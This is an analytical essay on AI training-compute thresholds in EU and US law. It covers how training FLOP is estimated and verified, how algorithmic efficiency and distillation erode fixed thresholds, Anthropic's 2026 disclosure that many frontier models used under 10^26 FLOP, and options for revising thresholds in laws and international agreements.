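The Commission lets providers choose any method, as long as they believe their estimate is accurate to within 30%. If a developer reports 5.2 x 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be between about 3.6 and 6.8 x 10^25. That whole range is above the EU threshold of 10^25, but a developer that reports 8 x 10^24 may have used slightly more than the threshold. The state laws specify neither a method nor a margin.

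Thirty per cent is fairly demanding. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates for models whose developers had disclosed enough detail, and the two methods' results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. A developer with complete logs should get closer agreement. For the legal test, the researchers would use the geometric mean of the two estimates (the square root of their product), which is within about 20% of each when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4.

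The provider must estimate the model's training compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining the method. If it doesn't, the provider must keep track of the total throughout the model's life. The Commission treats any later changes a provider makes to its own model as part of the same model, so training after release can also take the model over the threshold. A developer that plans 9 x 10^24 FLOP of pretraining and expects to add 2 x 10^24 of reinforcement learning should notify the Commission at the start, because the planned total exceeds the threshold.

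Erben and colleagues think a developer can be reasonably certain of the total training compute when it commits its chips, a few days to two weeks before pretraining. Several months earlier, it knows roughly how much hardware it will have, but the model's design may still change. Some developers may move towards updating a model continuously, with no single moment of commitment. In that case, the researchers would require notice when the developer adopts a training plan that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

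### Checking a reported figure

Few developers publish their training compute. When a company discloses the number of parameters and tokens, as Meta did for Llama 3.1, anyone can calculate the compute from them. Otherwise, outsiders must estimate it from reports about the company's chips or from the model's benchmark results. An outsider who knew that the pretraining run in the example used 16,000 chips for 65 days, but did not know the utilisation, could estimate its compute at anywhere from 1.8 to 5.4 x 10^25 FLOP. Mistaking total parameters for active ones could make an estimate ten times too high.

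Estimating compute from benchmark results is even riskier, because a developer with unusually efficient methods looks like one that used unusually large amounts of compute. Kaplan has written that public estimates of the training compute of Anthropic's models have typically been too high, and this may be one reason why. Erben and colleagues still see a use for such estimates, because a regulator can ask why a model performs surprisingly well for its reported compute. That seems a reasonable way to choose which reports to examine, but surprisingly good performance would be weak evidence that a report is false.

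Regulators can also compare the model-based and hardware-based estimates, and perhaps add a third based on electricity use. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. The comparison should catch careless mistakes, but it would miss a developer that invented a consistent set of figures.

Regulators could get more independent evidence from the cloud companies that rent out chips. Their billing records already show how many chips a customer used and for how long, and Ansari rates this kind of monitoring as deployable now. Software can also help distinguish AI training from other work. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work. Cloud records reveal less when a developer owns its data centres or divides a run among several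 providers. Jurisdiction is also a problem for the EU, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

Undeclared training runs are harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so a more thorough search would find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100 chips), mainly by their cooling equipment. At the speed and utilisation in the example, a site near that limit could cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 29 days and the 10^26 threshold in about 290. Investigators who find a site still have to learn what its chips are doing.

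A counter on the chip would provide more direct evidence. H100 chips already count their operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure controls, and that it would then take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

Even a perfect counter would record only how many operations a chip had performed. Regulators could use this count to confirm that a developer's hardware was incapable of a run of 10^26 operations in the time available, or that a declared run would fit within the recorded use, but not to tell which operations the law includes. Generating answers takes much the same computation whether they are for reinforcement learning or for customers, and a failed run looks like a successful one. Every exclusion in the definition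 therefore makes regulators more dependent on the developer's own records, which is why Erben and colleagues advise against excluding particular techniques.

Better records could reduce this dependence. Casper and colleagues propose requiring developers to submit an itemised report that lists each activity, the compute it used and the reason for any exemption. An auditor could compare the sum of those items with the total from billing records or chip counters. If that total were much higher than the reported sum, the developer would have to explain the difference.

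## How well training compute predicts capability

Even a verified compute total is useful to a regulator only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. They usually are when developers build them at about the same time and with similar methods, but compute is a much poorer guide when comparing models built two years apart.

### What scaling laws show

Researchers who train many models of different sizes find that pretraining loss falls very regularly as compute rises. The formulas that describe this are called scaling laws. In the simplest form:

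loss ≈ constant x compute^(-a)

An early study of language models put the exponent a at about 0.05. At that value, ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(-0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. Reducing loss this way is expensive, but developers can estimate the result before they pay for it. They train a series of small models, fit a curve to the losses, and use the curve to estimate the loss of a much larger model.

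Each curve applies to one combination of data, architecture and training procedure. A developer that improves any of these gets a new curve, usually a lower one. A scaling law therefore predicts how much a developer would gain by using more compute with its current methods, but not how the resulting model will compare with a rival's model trained on better data with half the compute.

It does not predict particular abilities either. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task 36% of the time. Gradual improvement can therefore look like a skill appearing suddenly. Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict, because they depend partly on how the model divides probability among the wrong answers, which pretraining loss does not measure.

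The computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) notes in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that code generation has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. Many published scaling laws also rest on fewer than 100 models. Researchers have since had some success predicting benchmark scores from smaller training runs that use the same recipe, but accuracy still varies a lot from task to task.

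Capability is in turn only loosely connected to harm. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, describe a chain in which compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. None of the correlations is perfect, and the errors accumulate. If each correlation were 0.8 and the errors were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

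### Whether compute is good enough for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds, which Hooker calls "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", but the two sides disagree less than this suggests. Heim and Koessler would use compute only as a first filter, a position Koessler also takes in a paper with Schuett and Anderljung. They concede that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, and cite Hooker on this point.

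Hooker's most striking evidence is that small models keep outperforming large ones. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which came out seven months earlier and has 22 times as many parameters. But the legal thresholds are based on training compute, which depends on the amount of training data as well as model size. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developer used 3.5 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon took only about five times as much compute, so the example still supports Hooker, but less strongly than the parameter counts suggest.

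Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to game. A developer might be able to lower its score on a benchmark without making the model much less useful, but with a given algorithm it cannot cut compute without losing capability. They regard better algorithms as natural progress, not circumvention. That is fair to the developer, but it does not help the regulator much, because a capable model below the threshold goes unexamined either way.

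They also expected the connection between compute and capability to weaken gradually. They advised regulators to count only pretraining, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and rarely more than 14%. Later evidence goes against both positions. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the growth of the best capability scores accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies were turning to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Counting only pretraining compute would have missed much of this acceleration. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

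Hooker has the stronger argument about the choice of number. None of the policies that used 10^25 or 10^26 justified the figure, and in mid-2024 no deployed model exceeded 10^26. The 2023 US executive order also set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One such model, xTrimoPGLM, soon used six times that much compute without seeming clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. A developer could also avoid the 10^23 threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Even Heim and Koessler concede that the risk at any given level of compute is highly uncertain.

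Their strongest argument is that a first filter has to use something regulators can measure cheaply and early, which rules out risk estimates, capability tests and, before release, the number of users. As an example of a first filter, they point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to assess systemic risks only if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Hooker would replace the fixed compute threshold with one that adjusts automatically and is based on several measures, which could still include compute.

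Training compute also used to indicate which developers could afford to comply with regulation. At the prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and one of 10^25 about $7 million, so a high threshold spared start-ups and universities. It still does, but it is no longer safe to assume that a developer below the threshold is small.

Several of Hooker's other objections apply more to compute thresholds used as limits than to those used as filters to select models for testing. Under a compute threshold, two models trained with equal compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training, and a threshold for single models does not cover what happens when a company connects several of them to each other and to outside tools. Heim and Koessler can reply that testing will reveal these differences, but it cannot catch a dangerous model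 that the filter never selected. The case for compute thresholds therefore depends mainly on how many dangerous models the filter misses.

### How quickly a fixed threshold goes out of date

The number of missed models depends largely on algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs C operations today will need this many after t years:

C / g^t

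To estimate g, researchers have to compare the capabilities of models from different years. Single benchmarks are poorly suited to this, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale. Each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model scores 50% on a benchmark when the two are equal. Enough models were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks to allow comparisons between models that were never tested on the same one. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index.

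The researchers then separated the effect of compute from the effect of better methods:

capability = k x ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of using more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The estimates averaged 0.168. They then held k fixed and calculated b for every other model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

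This figure is very rough. The original Llama models imply a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 a fourfold gain and Llama 3.1 a twentyfold gain. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The estimate is so sensitive because k is in the denominator of the exponent. If extra compute helps less, better algorithms must explain more of the observed progress. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. An earlier estimate, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on, was about threefold.

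| Yearly gain in efficiency | Where the figure comes from | Time for 10^26 FLOP to fall to 10^25 | Compute needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | Earlier estimate | 25 months | 3.7 x 10^24 |
| 4x | Llama 2 | 20 months | 1.6 x 10^24 |
| 6x | Central estimate | 15 months | 4.6 x 10^23 |
| 20x | Llama 3.1 | 9 months | 1.3 x 10^22 |

President Biden's executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold a little over three years ago. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that needed 10^26 operations then would now need less than a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25. Even if the compute needed falls only threefold each year, that capability would now need less than half of the EU's threshold.

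Chips are also getting cheaper, by a factor of about 1.3 a year for the same number of operations, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Combined with a sixfold gain in efficiency, this would cut the cost of a given capability almost eightfold each year. A capability that cost $70 million to train would cost about $9 million a year later and a little over $1 million the year after.

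I would be wary of extending these calculations for many years. Some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. Tom Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives a made-up example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. If real algorithms behave like this, the compute needed for a capability will fall more slowly once it is low, and the smallest figures in the table are probably too small. Ho and colleagues' formula assumes that efficiency improves equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test the alternative.

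Some of the measured efficiency gain may come from compute used after training. Reasoning models score higher partly because they use more compute to answer each question, but the formula includes only training compute, so it attributes the whole improvement to better algorithms. The distinction hardly matters for a law that also counts only training compute, because either way the model becomes more capable without getting closer to the threshold.

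A threshold meant to catch the most advanced models of the day, rather than a fixed capability, could keep working for longer if developers kept using more compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the largest runs would stay well above 10^26 while smaller models below it gained the previous year's capabilities. The threshold would miss many capable models but still catch the most advanced ones. Until December 2026, there was little public evidence that it was missing those as well.

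### Anthropic's disclosure about 10^26

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said these included some models that advanced the frontier, and that some took considerably less. Kaplan disclosed the same thing in an article published that day. Six years earlier, the two had led the scaling-law study that found the exponent of about 0.05.

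McCandlish accepted that publishing the figures had a competitive cost but thought the subject had become too important for silence.

The news surprised people who had been estimating Anthropic's compute from outside. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had speculated from the company's overall chip supply that it trained its Mythos model with around 10^27 FLOP. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this guess and notes that it roughly matched the long-run trend in training compute.

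That guess could still be right, since McCandlish spoke only of most models. Vladimir Nesov, in a LessWrong reply to backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, points out that this is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too, and that the models below the threshold probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8. These are informed guesses, but McCandlish said explicitly that at least some models that were at the frontier when they came out were below 10^26.

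According to backslashN, Anthropic has clarified that its figures include reinforcement learning. A regulator that also counted discarded training data or a teacher model's compute might get a higher total if Anthropic left those out. The statement also covers only released models. A company could train one very large model for internal use and sell several smaller models that learned from it and fall below the threshold.

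Under laws with a 10^26 FLOP threshold, a company's obligations depend largely on whether it has at least one model above the threshold. Suppose a developer with more than $500 million in revenue has trained one model with 3 x 10^26 FLOP and five with less than 10^26. The one large model makes it a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, so it must publish a safety framework. It does not have to publish a transparency report for any of the other five, even if one of them is the most capable model it sells. If it had not trained the large model, SB 53 would not apply to it.

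McCandlish thinks 10^26 is already too high. He said relying on it alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it described 10^26 as a starting point, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects this change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic cannot see their figures, so this comparison is a guess. But the recommendation would bring more of Anthropic's models under regulation, which makes the claim somewhat easier to believe.

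Kaplan thinks that as research becomes more productive, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in a training run, even with no limits on the pace of its internal research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If he is right, the threshold could eventually cover no frontier models. This is still a forecast, as the 2026 figures show only that one company's frontier models can fall below 10^26 FLOP, and other developers may train less efficiently.

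His explanation is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Other estimates support this, though less strongly. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms would have produced about 0.3 of those units, or slightly more than half, with no increase in compute. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithms' share at perhaps 60% to 80%.

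Compute still matters. Kaplan considers it perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than 1% of that. Much of the rest presumably went on serving customers, but developers also need many experiments to find the better algorithms that make a small final run possible. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to research compute raised to the power of 0.45, so doubling research compute without adding researchers would speed up progress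 by 37%.

A company's total compute no longer closely tracks the compute it uses in a single training run. A company with a hundred times more chips than its rival may not train a much larger model, but it can try many more ideas. A compute threshold for single training runs captures little of that advantage.

The disclosure also poses a problem for proposed international agreements that would slow AI development by monitoring large computing clusters. One such proposal, Plan A, would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors monitored every cluster big enough to use them. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough, or already are. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic used 3 x 10^26 FLOP to train Fable 5 and has since tripled its training efficiency, a developer with the new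 methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, and more to match Fable 5.2. These figures are Nesov's assumptions, but they show how a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP can be at the frontier even if some frontier capabilities need more compute.

### Longer reasoning and better tools

Developers can also make a model more capable with almost no additional training. Hooker cites an estimate, as do Heim and Koessler, that techniques applied after pretraining can improve a model as much as multiplying its training compute by 5 to 20. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 x 10^24 FLOP, half the EU's threshold, could perform like one trained with 10^26. Hooker considers this a serious defect in compute thresholds, while Heim and Koessler would allow for such gains when setting the threshold and test models with the improvements in place. Their approach works if the multiplier is fairly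 stable, but a threshold that allows for a fivefold gain would be four times too high if the gain were twentyfold.

Longer reasoning or repeated attempts at a single question add very little compute compared with training. The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 5.2 x 10^25 FLOP to train and uses 8 x 10^11 FLOP to generate each token. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 8 x 10^14 FLOP, and one of 100,000 tokens takes 8 x 10^16. The developer could generate about 650 million of the longer answers before using as much compute as training did.

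Reasoning models can outperform much larger models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini scored 2.16 at its highest setting. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called its largest model when it came out several months later, scored 2.09. o1-mini's advantage came from both inference compute and the reinforcement learning that taught it to reason.

Caputo (2025) recognized this problem for regulation early, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The laws then in preparation assumed that developers would get more capable models by scaling up pretraining, and Caputo thought that approach might be reaching its limits as companies turned to reasoning. Pretraining has not reached those limits. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's pretraining loss barely moved between mid-2024 and early 2025 but fell quickly in 2026. Compute thresholds have run into difficulty anyway, because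 better methods also seem to have driven much of the improvement in pretraining.

Unlike gains from training, gains from inference compute have to be paid for each time the model is used. To get these gains, a criminal who steals a model, or downloads one that its developer has published, also needs enough chips to run it at length. This probably offers some protection against individuals, but none against a large company that uses its own model for research, since the company has plenty of compute and a strong incentive to use it.

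Hooker also points to techniques that give a model better information. A model connected to a search system can use facts missing from its training data, and one with a long context window can read entire books before it answers. Hooker thinks this matters most for biological and cyber risks, where an attacker may lack current or specialised knowledge. Fine-tuning also takes little compute, typically less than 1% of the amount used in the original pretraining, according to Ansari.

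### Distillation

Distillation trains the gains from longer reasoning into a model's weights. A developer can have a strong model work through millions of problems at length, keep the good solutions and train a smaller model on them. The smaller model learns from worked answers, so it does not have to discover the methods by trial and error or extract them from messier text. It then uses less compute per answer than the larger model, and sometimes performs almost as well.

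This weakens a compute threshold less if the teacher model is above the threshold, because regulators then have a chance to test the capability before it spreads to smaller models. They would at least know what to look for, although laws with a 10^26 threshold give them no power over the smaller models. If the teacher is also below the threshold, regulators may not hear of the capability at all. Anthropic's disclosure makes this second case more likely than it seemed when legislators chose 10^26.

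A distilled model also needs a stronger "teacher" model to learn from, so distillation is better at spreading capabilities than at extending the frontier. Ho and colleagues estimated a sixfold yearly gain in training efficiency, but they excluded distilled models because the teacher's compute would have distorted the relationship between training compute and capability. A developer with access to a frontier model could probably cut its compute by more, so capabilities can spread faster than the estimate suggests.

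## Choosing the number and keeping it current

Better methods and distillation keep reducing the amount of training compute needed to reach a given capability. A legislature that adopts a compute threshold therefore has to choose an initial number and decide who may change it later.

### Above, at or below the frontier

In 2024 Heim and Koessler classified possible thresholds by their position relative to the current frontier. A threshold above the frontier, which then meant 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, covers only models that nobody has built yet. They considered these models the most important to include because their capabilities are hard to predict. There are also few of them, which keeps the burden of regulation low. But such a threshold leaves out every model already in use, including any that turns out to be dangerous.

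A threshold at the frontier, which in 2024 was 10^25 to 10^26, also covers the best current models. Developers may already have reported finding no dangerous capabilities in these models, but a government can check those reports and make sure that every developer runs the tests. A threshold below the frontier, which in 2024 meant 10^24 to 10^25, adds a margin of safety in case older models can do more than anyone has noticed. It also puts more burden on companies whose models later prove harmless than a higher threshold would. Heim and Koessler called a threshold this low "very cautious" for 2024, though they thought it might become justified if society adapted too slowly to more capable models.

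President Biden's executive order took the first approach and the EU took the second. The order's figure of 10^26 is no longer above the frontier. Some leading models now exceed it, while others, including most of Anthropic's 2026 models, used less compute.

The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read this as a moving standard, which means the Commission would have to raise the 10^25 FLOP threshold as the most advanced models improve. On that reading, a model could lose its legal classification as posing "systemic risk" because newer models had overtaken it, even though it could do as much harm as before.

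### How many models each threshold covers

Epoch AI's list of models at or above 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries through mid-2025. Epoch estimates that two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. Only nine of the estimates are high-precision. Eight models have no figure because the researchers inferred their scale from the models' performance and their developers' hardware. Another 22 models are probably below 10^25, but the researchers could not rule out that they reach it. The list already extends beyond the best-known AI companies and includes a model from the oil company Aramco and three video generators.

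In spring 2025, Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* forecast how quickly the number of models above compute thresholds would grow.

| Threshold | Listed by mid-2025 (Epoch AI) | Forecast for the start of 2027 (Epoch AI) | Forecast for the end of 2028 (Kumar and Manning) | Forecast for the start of 2030 (Epoch AI) |
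|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 | | 103 to 306 | |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | About 30 (10 to 80) | 45 to 148 | Over 200 (61 to 528) |

The forecasts agree fairly well. If the number of models above 10^26 FLOP grew at a steady rate between Epoch AI's two dates, it would be about 120 at the end of 2028, within Kumar and Manning's range. The number of models above lower thresholds has already grown this way. Developers trained two models with more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020 but released over 40 in 2023, according to Epoch AI, and by May 2025 there were at least 324 in all.

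The figure of 30 for the start of 2027 is probably too high. It assumes that compute in the largest training runs grows 4.6-fold a year and that other developers follow at some distance, but Anthropic stayed at the frontier with models below 10^26. Counts that rely on benchmark scores are also rough. When Epoch AI tested its method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. But Epoch AI's forecast covers only notable models and counts each large training run once, however many versions the developer releases, so a regulator that counted every version would have more to do.

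### Why one fixed number cannot do both jobs

These forecasts are the main argument for raising thresholds, because as a growing number of ordinary models cross them, the regulator has less attention for each one. Rising efficiency is the argument for lowering them.

Suppose a model needs 10^25 FLOP of training today before it can give real help with a biological weapon, and a legislature sets its threshold there. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer using the best methods will need only 2.8 x 10^23 FLOP for the same capability two years later. Another company then uses 2 x 10^25 FLOP to train a video generator that cannot help with weapons. No compute threshold can cover the dangerous model and exempt the video generator, because the dangerous model now takes less compute to train.

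A threshold that keeps pace with the largest training runs, which have historically grown about fourfold a year, would rise from 10^25 to 1.6 x 10^26 in those two years. One that tracks the compute needed to reach the dangerous capability would fall to 2.8 x 10^23, an almost 600-fold difference.

Heim and Koessler argue that efficiency sets only the maximum speed at which a threshold might need to fall. If defenders use AI as well as attackers do, or if society gets better at coping with attacks, a given capability becomes less dangerous and the threshold can fall more slowly or even rise. It should also rise if models of a certain size prove harmless. Efficiency is a reason to raise the threshold as well as to lower it, because it lets more start-ups and universities train models that would then need supervision. Cheaper chips are only a reason to raise it, because they change who can afford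 a training run of 10^25 operations but not what the resulting model can do.

A legislature therefore has to decide what the threshold is for, or use two thresholds. If the purpose is to inform the government about the newest models, the legislature can raise the threshold as frontier models use more compute. A threshold meant to keep a particular capability away from criminals has to fall as that capability takes less compute to achieve, and eventually the rule will cover so many developers that compute alone is no longer a practical test.

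### Ways to revise a threshold

LawAI, a legal research group that commented on the draft of the California Report, calls updating "perhaps the most important element of an AI policy". Without updates, a law may soon stop covering the systems it was written for. Methods of updating differ mainly in how fast they work and how well a developer can predict the result.

In the EU, the Commission can amend the threshold faster than most legislation can be changed, by using a delegated act. This is a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. Under the Act, the Commission is to consider algorithmic improvements and "increased hardware efficiency". Heim and Koessler suspect that the mention of hardware rests on a misunderstanding, since cheaper hardware does not make a model of a given size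 riskier. They also object that the list of factors omits better knowledge of which models are risky. Lowering the threshold would be harder than raising it, because it would bring in models that companies had already released, and the companies would need time to comply.

California's SB 53 is slower to update. From January 2027, a state department must recommend every year whether to change the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. SB 53 passed in September 2025 and took effect the following January. If legislators acted on the first recommendation on the same timetable, the new number would apply from January 2028, and by then a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency would have made it outdated again. Developers would have plenty of warning, though. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), California's choices in implementing the law are likely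 to matter well beyond the state. But other states would have to amend their own laws. New York copied California's definitions, and Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

A threshold could instead move automatically, for instance by staying at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. Kumar and Manning expect that rule to cover 14 to 16 new models a year until 2028, which would suit a regulator with a fixed staff. It would be much less convenient for developers, because a rival's training run could suddenly change their duties. Most companies also keep their training compute secret, so nobody would know the threshold unless the regulator published it.

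One huge training run could also exempt many other models from regulation. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 x 10^25. Only six of the 25 models on the list with numerical estimates reach that level. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in the same month as Grok-3 and one of the most capable models of its day, would have been exempt at an estimated 3.4 x 10^25. A relative threshold also never falls, so it doesn't address the decline in the compute needed to reach a given capability.

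A law could include a schedule that lowers the threshold each year by the expected gain in efficiency. Developers could look up the value years ahead, but legislators would have to guess the rate. Starting from 10^25 FLOP, dividing the threshold by three each year gives 1.1 x 10^24 after two years, while dividing it by twenty gives 2.5 x 10^22. Even the middle estimate of the rate would soon bring hundreds of models under the law.

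A more exact threshold would use effective compute, the compute a model would have needed to perform as well with older methods. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure performance for this purpose, a developer knows the figure only after training, and publishing it could show competitors how far the developer's algorithms have advanced.

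An agency or expert panel can weigh things that no formula includes, such as whether hospitals and software companies have become harder to attack. It can also act quickly. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that someone should examine the threshold at least every couple of months. But developers cannot calculate in advance what an agency or panel will decide, and large companies will lobby it. A fixed date for each decision and a few months' notice would reduce the uncertainty with little downside.

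The exact number matters less under the last method, which uses compute only as a filter and bases heavy duties on test results. In the example above, the threshold could stand at 2 x 10^23. After testing, the developer of the video generator would have no further duties, while the other developer would have to add safeguards. This seems the best arrangement for a filter, provided the tests are cheap enough to impose on hundreds of developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who disclosed the company's compute figures, also wants regulators to look at what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

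### Revisions proposed in 2026

None of the four laws changed its compute figure in 2026, but the main new proposals would lower it. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, recommended that the US government regulate developers of models above 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review these criteria at least once a year, with legal safeguards against too much discretion. The company added that a capability threshold may make sense later, as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

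David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, has led the opposition. In October he wrote that a bill drafted by Anthropic and circulating in Congress would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he argued that the proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOPs is about one-hundredth of the compute of leading models, which is around 10^27, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers and help their better-funded rivals (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

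Sacks is right that many more companies will pass 10^25, as the forecasts show. Anthropic's disclosure four days later seems to weaken his comparison with leading models. A factor of 100 may be correct for the largest models, but some frontier models are less than ten times above 10^25. Even after passing the compute threshold, a start-up would be exempt from the June framework until it met one of the two financial tests.

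California legislators have since taken up the lower number in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December. The bill would limit how the largest companies use their compute and newest models for AI research. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it would apply to developers that have trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP and spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past 12 months. The government would decide how the bill's limits change over time. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the bill in *RTFB* (2026), but would not have endorsed something similar a year earlier, because he would have feared that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively.

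### Thresholds in proposed international agreements

Compute thresholds vary much more among proposed international agreements than among laws. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals meant to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI, four of which specify thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban training above 10^25. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* would both set the ban at 10^27 and require a licence from 10^25.

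The thousandfold difference between the bans amounts to less than four years of progress at a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. Suppose all the drafters believed that a training run of 10^28 FLOP with today's methods would produce a system that nobody could control. A ban at 10^27 would keep that system out of reach for about 15 months, and a ban at 10^24 for a little over five years. Drafters can start high if they expect governments to revise the number regularly or to slow algorithmic research as well, but they have to start low if they expect revision to be slow.

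They also differ in how much existing AI they would give up. A ban at 10^27 would have allowed most, and perhaps all, of the Claude models released in 2026, subject to a licence. A ban at 10^24 would forbid even a repeat of the training run for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Epoch AI puts that run at 2.1 x 10^25. Scher and colleagues would also ban additional training above 10^23 on existing models, since otherwise developers could keep improving them.

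Some proposals also limit the speed of computing clusters, and this limit can matter more than the one on training. *A Narrow Path* would ban clusters faster than 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100 chips at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at that limit would take almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* allows ten times the speed, so a cluster could reach the same total in about 290 days.

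Low thresholds are much harder to enforce than high ones. At the same utilisation, a developer could break a ban at 10^24 in about 290 days with 100 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that a site of that size fits in a 12-metre shipping container with no distinctive cooling equipment. Breaking a ban at 10^27 in the same time would take 100,000 H100s, which are difficult to hide. A lower threshold also means more sites to check. They cite an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 megawatts, the size that satellites can reliably detect, while 10,000 to 30,000 are above 0.1 megawatts.

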